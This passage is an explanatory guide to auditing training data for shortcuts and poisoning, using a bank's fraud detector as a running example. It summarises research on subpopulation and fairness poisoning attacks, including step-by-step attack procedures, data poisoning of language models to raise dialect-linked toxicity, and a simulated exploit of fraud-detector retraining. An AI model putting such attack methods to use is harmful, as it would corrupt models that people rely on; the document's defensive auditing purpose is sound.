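A missing measurement can be informative because staff decide what to measure, and hospitals differ in which tests they order. If doctors order a test only for patients they are worried about, a model might learn that patients without the test tend to survive. The prediction then fails at a hospital that tests everyone. An attacker who can't forge a convincing value may still be able to leave the field blank, and a check that allows blanks will accept the record. The bank should therefore add a yes-or-no column for each field that can be empty, recording whether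 it is blank, and test those columns like any others.

Detectability is less informative for tabular data than for images, because a column that the model receives as input is detectable almost by definition. Auditors of tabular data therefore have to rely mostly on utility and expert judgement.

G-AUDIT is also weak at detecting rare features because mutual information is an average over the whole dataset. If a trigger appears in 100 of 100,000 records with balanced labels, and always with the same label, its z-score is 10 but its utility is only about 0.001, far below that of the patient's age in the table of skin lesions. This makes G-AUDIT better suited to finding widespread shortcuts than small planted triggers. It can also test only recorded attributes. In the skin-lesion audit, Drenkow and colleagues left out every image with a missing attribute, so they would have missed any pattern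 confined to those images.

### UNMASK and patterns that combine words

Many patterns in text, such as a second sentence that repeats most of the first, are neither single words nor recorded attributes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses GPT-4o to propose such patterns. The model reads small batches of examples without their labels and writes each pattern as a logical expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. Another language model checks that each expression matches its description, and a program removes near-duplicates.

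The program then evaluates every expression on 5,000 training examples and looks for links between each expression and each label using Fisher's exact test, which stays valid for small counts. Because it runs many tests, it limits the expected share of false alarms among the links it accepts to 5%. A link must also show up again in examples that the first round didn't use.

MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns in this dataset, of which 172 were usable and distinct. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored best in the statistical tests. These included two patterns that researchers already knew about. Overlap between the sentences is linked to implication, and words such as "not" in the second sentence are linked to contradiction.

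The last stage tests whether a trained model relies on the pattern. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, so the correct label stays the same. If the model's confidence in the label linked to the pattern drops, the pattern was influencing the model. Reducing the overlap to less than half of the words lowered confidence in "implies" by about 13 percentage points. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained model of similar design, relied on six.

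The tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had the strongest statistical link, but it failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The evidence is thin, because they had only 27 edited examples, which may have been too few to confirm an effect. Removing the pattern lowered the models' confidence by about 7 points, nearly as much as removing "not" and similar words (8 points), for which they had 421 examples.

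In their results on film reviews, words like "excellent" had strong links to the label, but removing them changed the model's confidence by less than one point on average. That may be partly because the edits had to keep the review positive, so the model could still use other positive words. These links are a legitimate part of the task, but a purely statistical search would have flagged them anyway.

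UNMASK also found patterns that word counts missed. In a dataset of toxic comments, the ten single words most strongly linked to toxicity were all insults. But six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, which shows that mentions of these groups were linked to toxicity in the data. UNMASK's first stages also work on preference data, without a trained model. In the safety section of a preference benchmark, the odds of an apologetic refusal differed by a factor of 161 between the two sides of the comparison.

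Running the language models for MNLI cost $9.54, most of it for the edits. The cost is low because the sample is small, so the method is poor at finding rare triggers. The toxic-comment dataset has about 269,000 training examples. If 250 of them contained a trigger, a random sample of 5,000 would include about five, which is the minimum for testing a pattern, and the first round would include only three or four of those. GPT-4o would also have to identify the trigger. The inspector can run any expression on the full dataset with little compute, but someone has to think of the expression first. The method misses patterns that no short expression can capture, such as style or topic.

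### Searching image datasets

Images rarely come with a list of what they show, so the first step is hardest for them. ConceptScope (Choi and Lim, 2025) builds such a list before anyone trains a model for the task. It uses CLIP, an existing model that matches images with descriptions. ConceptScope trains another network to break CLIP's internal representation into thousands of concepts, such as "beach" or "shell", then measures how strongly each concept is present in each class.

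ConceptScope separates relevant concepts from background by covering the part of an image where a concept appears and measuring how much worse the rest matches the class name. It also does the reverse, keeping only that part. It counts a concept as a bias if the concept matters little in these tests but is unusually strong in the class. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are under water. Choi and Lim also found that pictures of bridegrooms were linked with East Asian settings and, in another dataset, that ice rinks were linked with New York City.

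On two benchmarks with known biases, the top ten pictures that ConceptScope retrieved for each bias all contained it. On a third, harder benchmark, 73–74% did, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. But ConceptScope can find only what CLIP recognises, and it locates concepts on a coarse grid, so small objects are harder to locate precisely. It also averages each concept over a whole class, so a sticker in 1% of the pictures would hardly raise the average, even if every picture with the sticker had the wrong label.

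*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method for testing whether a model uses an attribute the inspector already suspects. It compares three models: the one being tested, one trained for the same task on data balanced for that attribute, and one trained to predict the attribute. For each test picture, a standard technique estimates how much each region contributed to each model's answer. OSCAR ranks the regions by contribution and takes each region's median rank over all the pictures, which gives one ranking per model for the whole dataset.

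If a model that looks for blond hair also looks at the regions that reveal a person's gender, it may be using gender as a shortcut. Some overlap is legitimate, so OSCAR first subtracts whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain. Let e_T and e_A be what remains of the suspect model's and the attribute model's rankings after a linear regression on the balanced model's. The test statistic is the partial correlation

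ρ = corr(e_T, e_A)

To see whether ρ could be due to chance, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and recomputes ρ each time. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling removes this similarity, so the test may make a result look more certain than it is.

Achara and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men, and found that ρ was 0.96. For chest X-rays and brain scans with a similar imbalance between the sexes, ρ was about 0.9. As they added more counterexamples to the training data, ρ fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

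The experiments also show why detecting an attribute in a model's internal representation doesn't prove that the model uses it as a shortcut. Gender was almost as easy to read from the balanced face model (AUC 0.97) as from the biased one (0.98), but the balanced model did much better on the groups that the biased one got wrong.

OSCAR needs roughly aligned pictures, such as cropped faces or X-rays, and a label for the suspect attribute. It also needs enough counterexamples to train the balanced model, and these are scarce in the most biased datasets. Even for the faces, Achara and colleagues found only 1,374 of the 2,500 blond men they wanted. Like ConceptScope, OSCAR can also overlook a pattern that affects only a few pictures. A follow-up by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, addresses this by computing the scores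 for each picture and grouping similar ones. It found several shortcut patterns within single datasets, but it still requires the inspector to name the attribute in advance.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Patterns it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score test | Labels and a list of simple features | Counting | Combinations nobody listed; very rare triggers; triggers for a label that nearly every example has |
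| G-AUDIT | Labels and metadata | Several small models per attribute | Anything not recorded; rare features |
| UNMASK | Labels; a trained model for the last stage | About $10 in fees, plus the trained model | Rare triggers; style and topic |
| ConceptScope | Class labels | One network, reusable for similar pictures | Concepts unknown to CLIP; small or rare objects |
| OSCAR | Labels, attribute labels and aligned pictures | Three trained models | Attributes nobody suspected; patterns in a few pictures |

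OSCAR and the last stage of UNMASK require a trained model. To use them before training the final model, a developer can train a small trial model, but the results may not apply to the final one. BERT relied on three patterns that RoBERTa did not, and in the X-ray experiments, two image models trained on the same data seemed to use different regions. The developer has good reason to act if the trial model relies on a pattern, but the final model may still rely on patterns that the trial model doesn't.

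The z-score test is the obvious place for the bank to start, calculated with exact probabilities and run separately on the payments its older system flagged. The bank can add G-AUDIT's utility score with little extra work, since the source inventory already records each payment's origin. None of the five methods reliably detects a trigger that appears in only a few dozen records, so for such triggers the bank depends more on controlling who can write to the data.

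### Judging whether a link belongs to the task

Choi and Lim count it as an advantage that ConceptScope decides automatically which concepts are biases. But it decides by measuring how well a picture matches the name of its class, which is only a stand-in for the task. It could choose wrongly if the developer cared about the habitat, as in the waterbird example. Drenkow and colleagues leave this decision to experts, because a feature with high utility and high detectability may simply be a good predictor.

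The expert has to know the process behind the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models that predicted the quality of sheet metal from production speed instead of the forces on the metal. Both measurements came from genuine sensor readings, so it takes an engineer to tell which one matters.

Suppose the bank's search finds three features linked to fraud: gift cards, round amounts and a blank delivery address. A fraud investigator would probably keep gift cards, because thieves can resell them easily. The round amounts come from the processor's software and have nothing to do with fraud. The blank addresses could be a real sign of fraud, since thieves may prefer digital goods, which don't need a delivery address, but the processor might also have dropped the field from a few batches. The investigator can check by comparing the blank addresses with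 the batch records. If they all come from two batches, the link isn't a real sign of fraud, though the data alone can't show whether a fault or an attack caused it.

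## Estimating which groups are easiest to target

The search for patterns gives the bank a list of features its model might misuse, but an attacker who only wants to get gift-card fraud through may not need any of them. They can add false examples of gift-card payments without changing how the model behaves otherwise. This is called a subpopulation attack, and some groups are much easier to target this way than others.

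### How a subpopulation attack works

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack and tested it on tables, images and text. In the paper, the attacker can add training examples but can't see the developer's data or the model's parameters, and works from a separate dataset of the same kind.

The attacker can pick a group in two ways. FeatureMatch selects examples by recorded attributes, such as a certain education, race and gender. ClusterMatch works without recorded attributes by training a substitute model and clustering the examples by the model's internal representations of them, into 100 groups, for example. Either way, the attacker takes examples of the chosen group from the separate dataset, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data.

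Jagielski and colleagues measured two effects on new cases. *Target damage* is the rise in the error rate within the group, and *collateral damage* is the rise for everyone else. With one false example for each genuine one in the group, ClusterMatch had these average effects on the five worst-hit groups:

| Data | Target damage, smaller model | Target damage, larger model | Collateral damage, larger model |
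|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 32.7 points | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Photographs of faces | 13.2 points | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews | 2.9 points | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

For one group of faces, 29 false examples in a training set of 7,000 raised the error rate by 50 percentage points. This increase overstates what an attacker could expect, because the researchers picked the most affected groups after seeing the results, and some groups had few test cases.

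If a group makes up a share w of the test set, overall accuracy falls by

w × (target damage) + (1 − w) × (collateral damage).

For a group that makes up 1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the drop is about 0.6 + 1.3 = 1.9 points. Most of it comes from collateral damage, so a more precise attack would be even harder to notice. A developer who has never trained a model on clean data also has no earlier score to compare with.

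Learning methods that make local decisions are inherently vulnerable to poisoning. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by a vote among the most similar training examples, so whoever supplies most of those examples decides the answer. Jagielski and colleagues prove a general version of this for learners that make a separate decision for each group. If n training examples come from k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them, and an attacker needs no more than that many false examples to make the learner's answer for that group unreliable. If the group has 50 genuine examples and the attacker adds 50 with the opposite label, the learner has no basis for choosing between the two labels.

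Neural networks' predictions seem to be only partly local. Even with two false examples for each genuine one, no group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy. The proof also covers only automatic defences, so a person who knows the correct labels can still catch the attack.

### Difficulty and the loss difference

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, asked why some groups are easier to attack. They defined a group's difficulty as

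difficulty = |S_p| / |S_c|

where S_c is the whole clean training set and S_p is the smallest set of poisoned examples they could find that makes the model misclassify at least half the group. They settled on half because a few unusual cases often determined the result when they required every case to fail.

Their models were linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets, varying the distance between the classes and the share of random labels, and attacked more than 12,000 groups. When the classes overlapped, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest group they illustrated needed poison equal to only 3.5% of the clean data. Groups differed much more when the classes were well separated. In one dataset, the poison needed ranged from about 5% to 36%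 of the clean data.

The best predictor of difficulty was the *loss difference*. Loss measures how badly a model fits its data. For a group G,

Δ(G) = min L(h; S_c) − L(h_clean; S_c)

where h_clean is the ordinary model and the minimum is over models h that misclassify at least half of G. Δ(G) is therefore the price, in worse performance on the clean data, of failing the group. If it is small, the model can fail the group while treating everyone else almost as before, and few clean examples resist the attack.

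For the bank, gift-card frauds may have a small loss difference because they resemble many legitimate gift-card payments, so a slight shift of the model's boundary could let them through. Frauds that involve twenty purchases within a minute may have a large loss difference, even if they are equally rare, because a model that accepted them would also have to accept many other rapid-purchase frauds.

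The correlation may look stronger than it would with other attacks, because Rose and colleagues' attack steers the model towards a chosen target model, and they calculated the loss difference from the same kind of target model. The difficulty of an attack also depends heavily on the target. For one group, the attack needed 87 poisoned examples with a good target and 647 with a poor one. An inspector who searches carelessly for the target model h will therefore overestimate the difficulty and may wrongly conclude that a group is safe.

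### Why size and demographic labels predict poorly

Rose and colleagues repeated the test on UCI Adult, a standard set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They formed 4,338 groups of lower earners from combinations of up to three attributes. In 1,602 of these groups, the clean model already misclassified at least half the cases, so no attack was needed. In the other 2,736, the loss difference again correlated strongly with how difficult the group was to attack. Group size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group did not correlate strongly with difficulty.

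Two groups of female clerical workers differed only in recorded relationship status. They were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. But the difficulty of targeting them was 0.07 (roughly 1,100 poisoned examples) for women recorded as "not in family" and 0.02 (roughly 310) for those recorded as "unmarried", a difference no one could have guessed from the labels.

Another meaningful clue was the share of higher earners among people with the same attributes. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, a higher share usually made the attack easier, because those higher earners already pulled the model towards the wrong answer. But groups with nearly the same share still varied widely in how easy they were to attack.

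The earlier formula, p = n × s / (1 − s), therefore gives only a rough estimate of how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. It assumes that only similar examples counteract the poison, which is close to true for a model that bases each prediction on nearby examples. In a linear model, every example affects the same boundary, so the rest of the data can help or hinder the attacker.

### Whether larger models are more exposed

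Rose and colleagues tested only linear models. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on models of different sizes, using the Adult records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. Their attacker changed the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones. When the attacker flipped two thirds of a group's labels, target damage was greater in the largest models than in the smallest, by 89% on the Adult records, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs.

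The researchers' explanation is that larger models are more vulnerable because they can change their decision boundary around one group without affecting the others. The difference between models was greatest for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, the attack lowered a very small language model's accuracy by 2 points and a larger one's by 82 points. In the largest groups, the models differed by only about 2 points.

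The smallest groups suffered little damage, averaging 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. The attacker could only relabel existing records, so a group of 40 comments allowed at most 27 false examples. An attacker who can add records has no such limit, so small groups may not be safe. Larger groups also received far more poison in these experiments, which may explain why Gupta and colleagues found that damage rose with group size, while Rose and colleagues found no clear link between size and difficulty.

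Later work only partly supports the finding about model size. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two language models on ordinary instructions mixed with African American Vernacular English prompts paired with toxic answers. Even at low poisoning rates, toxicity rose for prompts in that dialect but hardly changed for the same prompts in standard English. The 3-billion-parameter model was affected more than the 1-billion-parameter model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

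Other results suggest the opposite. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, larger models kept less of the planted opinion after instruction training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), randomly flipping 20% of the training labels in a set of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear model, by 7 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point.

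These attacks had different aims. A flexible model can learn a separate rule for one group, which helps an attacker who targets that group, but its flexibility may also help it absorb errors scattered across the dataset. Later clean training may also undo some of the damage. A developer needs to test the model and training stages that will be used, because counting parameters can't settle the question.

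### Attacks on fairness measures

Some attackers want a model to treat groups unequally. When Jagielski and colleagues targeted Black women with a high-school education in the Adult dataset, the model's accuracy for that group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an attack to reduce the ratio

D = (share of the disadvantaged group given the favourable outcome) / (share of the advantaged group given it).

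US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that D should be at least 0.8. The attack starts with mislabelled examples and adjusts their features step by step to widen the gap. On COMPAS, a dataset recording whether 6,167 offenders in Florida were rearrested within two years, the attack made the model wrongly deny the favourable prediction to more of the disadvantaged group and wrongly give it to more of the advantaged group. When the attacker had to work from a substitute model, accuracy became erratic once the poison passed about 20%, which would make the attack easier to notice.

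In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) used a simpler method. They placed false examples right beside a real person's data, keeping the same group but giving the examples the opposite label. They suggest that an attacker might want better treatment in a loan decision, or might want to discredit a government system by making it look unfair.

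Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, built a stronger attack that works on more kinds of model. The attacker repeats four steps until the poisoning budget runs out:

1. Train a substitute model on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find people whose predictions go against their group, meaning advantaged people with an unfavourable prediction or disadvantaged people with a favourable one.
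3. Estimate which of the two groups would widen the gap more.
4. Add copies of those people's records, with labels that match the group.

The attacker builds 100 poisoned datasets this way and keeps the one that best balances unfairness and accuracy. Chan and Tong prove that, with an unlimited budget, a related strategy can make a naive Bayes classifier (a simple model that treats features as independent within each class) base its predictions on the group alone.

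They measured the gap in favourable outcomes between men and women, and the equalised odds difference. The latter compares the groups' true positive rates and their false positive rates, and takes the larger gap. Both measures run from 0 to 1. On COMPAS, the attack changed the results as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in favourable outcomes | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.9 points | +0.78 | +0.78 |
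| Logistic regression | −28.1 points | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Decision tree | −30.6 points | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | −4.4 points | +0.11 | +0.16 |

These results required as many poisoned records as clean ones, and any developer would notice a 28-point loss of accuracy, although Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy. Against logistic regression, a version of Mehrabi and colleagues' attack widened the gap by 0.61 and reduced accuracy by only 13 points. The main advantage of Chan and Tong's method is that it also works on decision trees, where the older attacks had almost no effect.

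Similar attacks exist for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Fairis* (2026) cites one that raised disparity by 90%, and *Spattack* (2025) targets groups of users in recommendation systems. No participant in federated learning can inspect all the records, so checks on the finished model matter more.

### Which disparity checks reveal an attack

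A crude attack that favours one group and penalises the other shows up in every common measure. A subtler one may not. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are creditworthy, and a lender's model approves 90% of them and 10% of the rest. After an attack on group B, it approves only 60% of B's creditworthy applicants but 40% of the others. (These figures are invented.)

| Check | Before | After |
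|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of approval rates, D | 1 | 1 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | 0 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0 | 0.3 |

The approval rate in group B is still 50%, so the first two checks miss the attack. The average odds difference, which Solans and colleagues used, also misses it because it averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, which cancel out here. An inspector should therefore look at both error rates for each group separately. The abbreviation EOD can be confusing because Mehrabi and colleagues use it for a measure that compares only true positive rates.

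Error rates depend on correct labels, so they can mislead if the attacker has also changed the test set. This is a reason to report approval rates as well, since they can be calculated without labels. The groups also have to be narrow enough, because a comparison of men and women could easily miss an attack on Black women with a high-school education. However, each narrow group needs enough test cases to give a reliable rate.

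A disparity alone doesn't show intent. Before Chan and Tong poisoned the data, 65% of the advantaged group in COMPAS and 53% of the other group had the favourable label. The 1,602 Adult groups that the clean model already failed would also have looked suspicious. An inspector can retrain the model without a suspect source and see whether the gap narrows. If it does, the source contributed to the gap, but an honest supplier with skewed records would have the same effect. Someone who wants to discredit the system may want an inspector to find the gap.

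### Ranking the groups

A developer can use the loss difference to look for exposed groups before an attack. The calculation has to use data the developer trusts, because any poisoned examples already in the data would distort the result.

1. *Define the groups.* Start with the combinations from the coverage count, such as "fraud" with "gift card". Then add clusters from a trained model's last layer, since an attacker may not use the developer's categories. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues' attack did 32.7 points of damage to the worst five clusters from the last layer, compared with 18.7 for clusters of raw pixels.
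2. *Estimate the loss difference for each group.* Train the ordinary model and record its loss. Then add copies of the group's examples with the wrong label until the model misclassifies at least half the group, and measure this model's loss on the original data. Repeat with different numbers of copies and keep the lowest loss. List groups that the ordinary model already fails separately, since they need repair whether or not anyone attacks them.
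3. *Rank the groups from the smallest difference to the largest*, and compare the ranking with the source inventory. A group with a small difference is most urgent if an outsider can write to it.
4. *Test the top groups on the real model.* In a private copy of the data, add half as many false examples as there are genuine ones, then equal numbers, then twice as many, and measure the damage.

Rose and colleagues aimed for 11 target error rates per group, which would mean training about 30,000 models for the Adult groups. That is feasible for a linear model but not for a large neural network. A developer could instead keep the network's representations fixed and retrain only its last layer. Rose and colleagues suggest that their findings may carry over to such representations, but they didn't test this, so the trial attacks in step 4 are still necessary. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks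 as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a clean model to make similar estimates for single examples.

If gift-card fraud ranks first on the bank's list, finding a second source of gift-card cases becomes more urgent. The bank should also have an investigator review gift-card payments with either label, because false records meant to let fraud through would be labelled "legitimate", not "fraud". It should then repeat the ranking, because new data moves the model's boundary and may expose a different group.

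The bank shouldn't rely on automatic methods that give more weight to neglected groups. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and repeats them in a second round of training. In a subpopulation attack on bird photographs, the method picked out 95% of the rarest genuine group, waterbirds on land, but also 98% of the poisoned pictures. Across their experiments, such methods raised one attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Extra weight is safer for records whose labels someone has checked.

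## Deciding whether a bias is exploitable or only an imbalance

The bank now has an inventory of its sources, a list of suspicious correlations and a ranking of exposed groups. Nearly every entry is a bias, but the bank can't treat them all as security problems. A bias is exploitable if someone could realistically use it to get a result they want from the model. Otherwise it is an ordinary imbalance, which the bank may still need to correct because it makes the model inaccurate or unfair.

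### Five questions about a bias

The test below combines separate lines of research. It is not an established standard, and no study has tried it as a whole.

| Topic | Question | How to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can an outsider write to the affected data? | Check the source inventory, for records and labels separately |
| Budget | Would a few false examples change the outcome? | Count the genuine examples, estimate the loss difference or a measure described below, then run a trial attack on a private copy |
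| Reliance | Does the model rely on the pattern? | Change the pattern in test inputs and compare the answers; for stronger evidence, train a second model on data without it |
| Inputs | Can the attacker produce or choose matching inputs once the model is in use? | List the features an outsider controls and find out who sets the rest |
| Evaluation | Would normal evaluation miss the damage? | Multiply the likely damage by the group's share of the test set |

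A bias can be exploitable even if the answer to some of the five questions is no. An attacker who wants to poison the data needs access to it and an attack that works with few enough poisoned examples. Exploiting a pattern the model has already learned requires that the model relies on the pattern and that the attacker can produce inputs that match it, like the thief who steals £199.37 instead of £200. Poisoning may also teach the model to use a pattern it currently ignores.

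To profit from poisoned data, a thief must also submit payments that match the poisoned pattern. An attacker who wants the model to block a rival shop's honest customers doesn't have to, because the customers make those payments themselves. Whether the usual tests would catch the damage mostly affects how urgent it is to fix the bias, since damage they miss can last much longer.

Attackers may have enough access to poison the training data even if they can't edit it or choose its labels. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated attacks on the kind of system the bank uses. Outsiders couldn't edit the training file, and the financial institution assigned the labels. But the institution regularly retrained its detector on recent payments, and any fraud the detector had missed went into the training data as "legitimate". The simulated thief committed modest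 frauds that the detector missed, waited for it to be retrained, and then stole larger amounts.

Malware detection has a similar weakness. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes developers who collect new files from platforms where anyone can upload. Even if someone checks every label, an attacker can add a trigger to harmless programs and upload them with the correct label, "harmless". An inspector should therefore ask whether outsiders' ordinary activity ends up in the data, as well as who can edit it.

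Matching inputs are often hard to produce. In one of the malware datasets, an attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking the program, although Yang and colleagues still built triggers from those 17. A thief can choose the amount and time of a payment, but the bank calculates other features from the customer's history. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) adds that attackers can't observe some of the features.

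### Measuring vulnerability without running an attack

A trial attack is the most direct way to answer the budget question, but running one for every important case takes a lot of computing. Xu and colleagues looked for measures that need only clean models. They studied clean-label attacks that alter 1% of the training pictures to make the model put a single test picture in a chosen wrong class. Their attacker knows the clean data and the training method.

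Researchers attacked 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the 900 combinations of picture and wrong class, and in less than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the safety of any particular case.

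Xu and colleagues reasoned that a case the model keeps changing its mind about during ordinary training should be easy to poison. *Ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) measures how often the model gets a case x right over many training runs:

EPA = (1 / (M × N)) × Σ_m Σ_n 1{f_{m,n}(x) = y}

Here f_{m,n} is the model after n passes through the data in run m, y is the true label, and 1{…} equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 100 runs of 40 passes each, a picture that the model classified correctly 3,000 times out of 4,000 would have an EPA of 0.75.

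For each class, the researchers attacked the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA pictures and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. Some of this difference would exist without an attack, because the low-EPA group includes pictures that clean models already misclassify. But when the test was limited to pictures that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, a different attack succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA pictures and 94.7% of low-EPA ones.

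The model's final confidence is easier to obtain than EPA, but it didn't work as a substitute. In one comparison, the model was slightly more confident about the pictures that were easier to poison. Its average confidence was 0.9985 for high-EPA pictures, where the attack succeeded on 46.8%, and 0.9999 for a group with lower EPA, where it succeeded on 90.5%.

EPA requires the true label. The *dominant prediction score* (DPS) avoids this by using whichever label k the model predicts most often:

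DPS = max over k of (1 / (M × N)) × Σ_m Σ_n 1{f_{m,n}(x) = k}

For the fifth of CIFAR-10 test pictures with the highest DPS, the most common prediction was correct 99.55% of the time, compared with 80.24% over the whole test set. The gap could be worse for rare classes. If the bank's model calls a certain fraud "legitimate" in every run, that fraud's DPS is 1, the highest possible value, even though the model already gets it wrong.

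Neither score depends on which wrong answer the attacker wants. The *poisoning distance* does. It is the size of the smallest single training step that makes a clean model give the wrong answer y_p:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w_c − η × g) = y_p}

The clean model has parameters w_c, and g is the gradient of its loss on x with y_p as the label. Moving against g makes y_p more likely, and η is the step size.

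Xu and colleagues then take the parameters at the end of that step, w_p, and ask how much poison would be needed for training to settle there. The clean data pulls the model away from w_p, and a poisoned example can pull back only so hard. This gives a lower bound on the budget, as a share of the data:

τ = max{⟨w_p, g(D_c)⟩ / K, 0}

Here g(D_c) is the average gradient on the clean data at w_p, the angle brackets denote a dot product, and K is a constant that depends only on the number of classes. The bound applies only to reaching that w_p. Another model might make the same mistake and take less poison to reach, so an attack smaller than τ could still succeed. A budget above τ doesn't guarantee success either. The average values of τ for the easiest and hardest wrong classes were between 0.04% and 0.34%, but many attacks with a budget of 1% failed.

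Both measures are therefore more useful for ranking, though they sometimes rank wrongly. For example, pictures of horses had a larger poisoning distance for the easiest wrong class than for the hardest. Both measures are faster than EPA, which needs many training runs, although the same runs can be used for every picture. For one picture and all nine wrong classes, δ took 1.3 seconds on one clean model and τ took about 30 seconds.

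EPA is better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary cases. Among 200 randomly chosen pictures of planes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. EPA is also more informative when the poisoning budget is small. For pictures of dogs, a budget of 1% worked nearly every time regardless of EPA, but at 0.1% the attack succeeded on 26% of high-EPA pictures and 66% of low-EPA ones.

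On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each, EPA didn't consistently predict whether attacks would succeed, and one attack worked less often on low-EPA pictures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning the model hadn't learned the classes well enough for changes in its predictions to be informative. The bank has only 14 gift-card frauds to train on, so the measures may be least reliable for the group it most wants to check. The measures also don't cover backdoors, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

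### Dataset properties that limit damage to linear models

Researchers can prove more about linear models, which add up weighted features to give each example a score. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked why the same attacks badly damage models trained on some datasets and barely affect others. The attacks aim at general degradation. Three properties of the scores turned out to matter:

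- *Separability* (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- *Standard deviation* (SD) is the spread of scores within the classes.
- *Constraint size* (Size) is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted example could have. It limits how extreme a poisoned example can be.

They proved that, for an attacker who can add poison equal to a share ε of the clean data,

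error after the worst attack ≤ L(h_c) + ε × ℓ(Size)

where L(h_c) is the clean model's average loss on clean data and ℓ(Size) is the loss on an example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary by the full constraint size. For the hinge loss, which linear support vector machines use, ℓ(Size) is 1 + Size. Suppose the clean loss is 0.1 and ε is 3%. With a Size of 2, the error can't exceed 0.1 + 0.03 × 3 = 19%. With a Size of 10, the limit is 43%. Well-separated classes with little spread make the clean loss smaller, which lowers the limit further.

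The best known attacks, with 3% poison, had these effects on support vector machines:

| Dataset | Error before | Rise in error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron (spam emails) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
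| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A model's accuracy before an attack does not reliably predict its vulnerability. The Adult model made the most errors before the attack but lost little additional accuracy, while the most accurate model lost the most. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios only on examples that the clean model classified correctly, because Adult's many errors would otherwise distort the comparison. They describe the link between the ratios and the damage as a correlation, although in a preliminary test, changing one property at a time also changed the damage.

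A developer can reduce the constraint size by rejecting extreme examples. On the Enron emails, two such filters raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and reduced the rise in error from 31.9 to 25.6 points, which still left the model badly damaged. If the bank rejected impossible values, such as a negative purchase amount, it would limit how far one false record can shift the model, but it wouldn't stop false records that look ordinary.

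A dataset that resists general degradation may still contain exposed groups. Adult is one of the most robust datasets in the table, but Rose and colleagues found groups in it that were much easier to target than others. The ratios are therefore useful for comparing datasets or sets of features, but they can't replace the loss difference for each group.

### Counting the labels behind one decision

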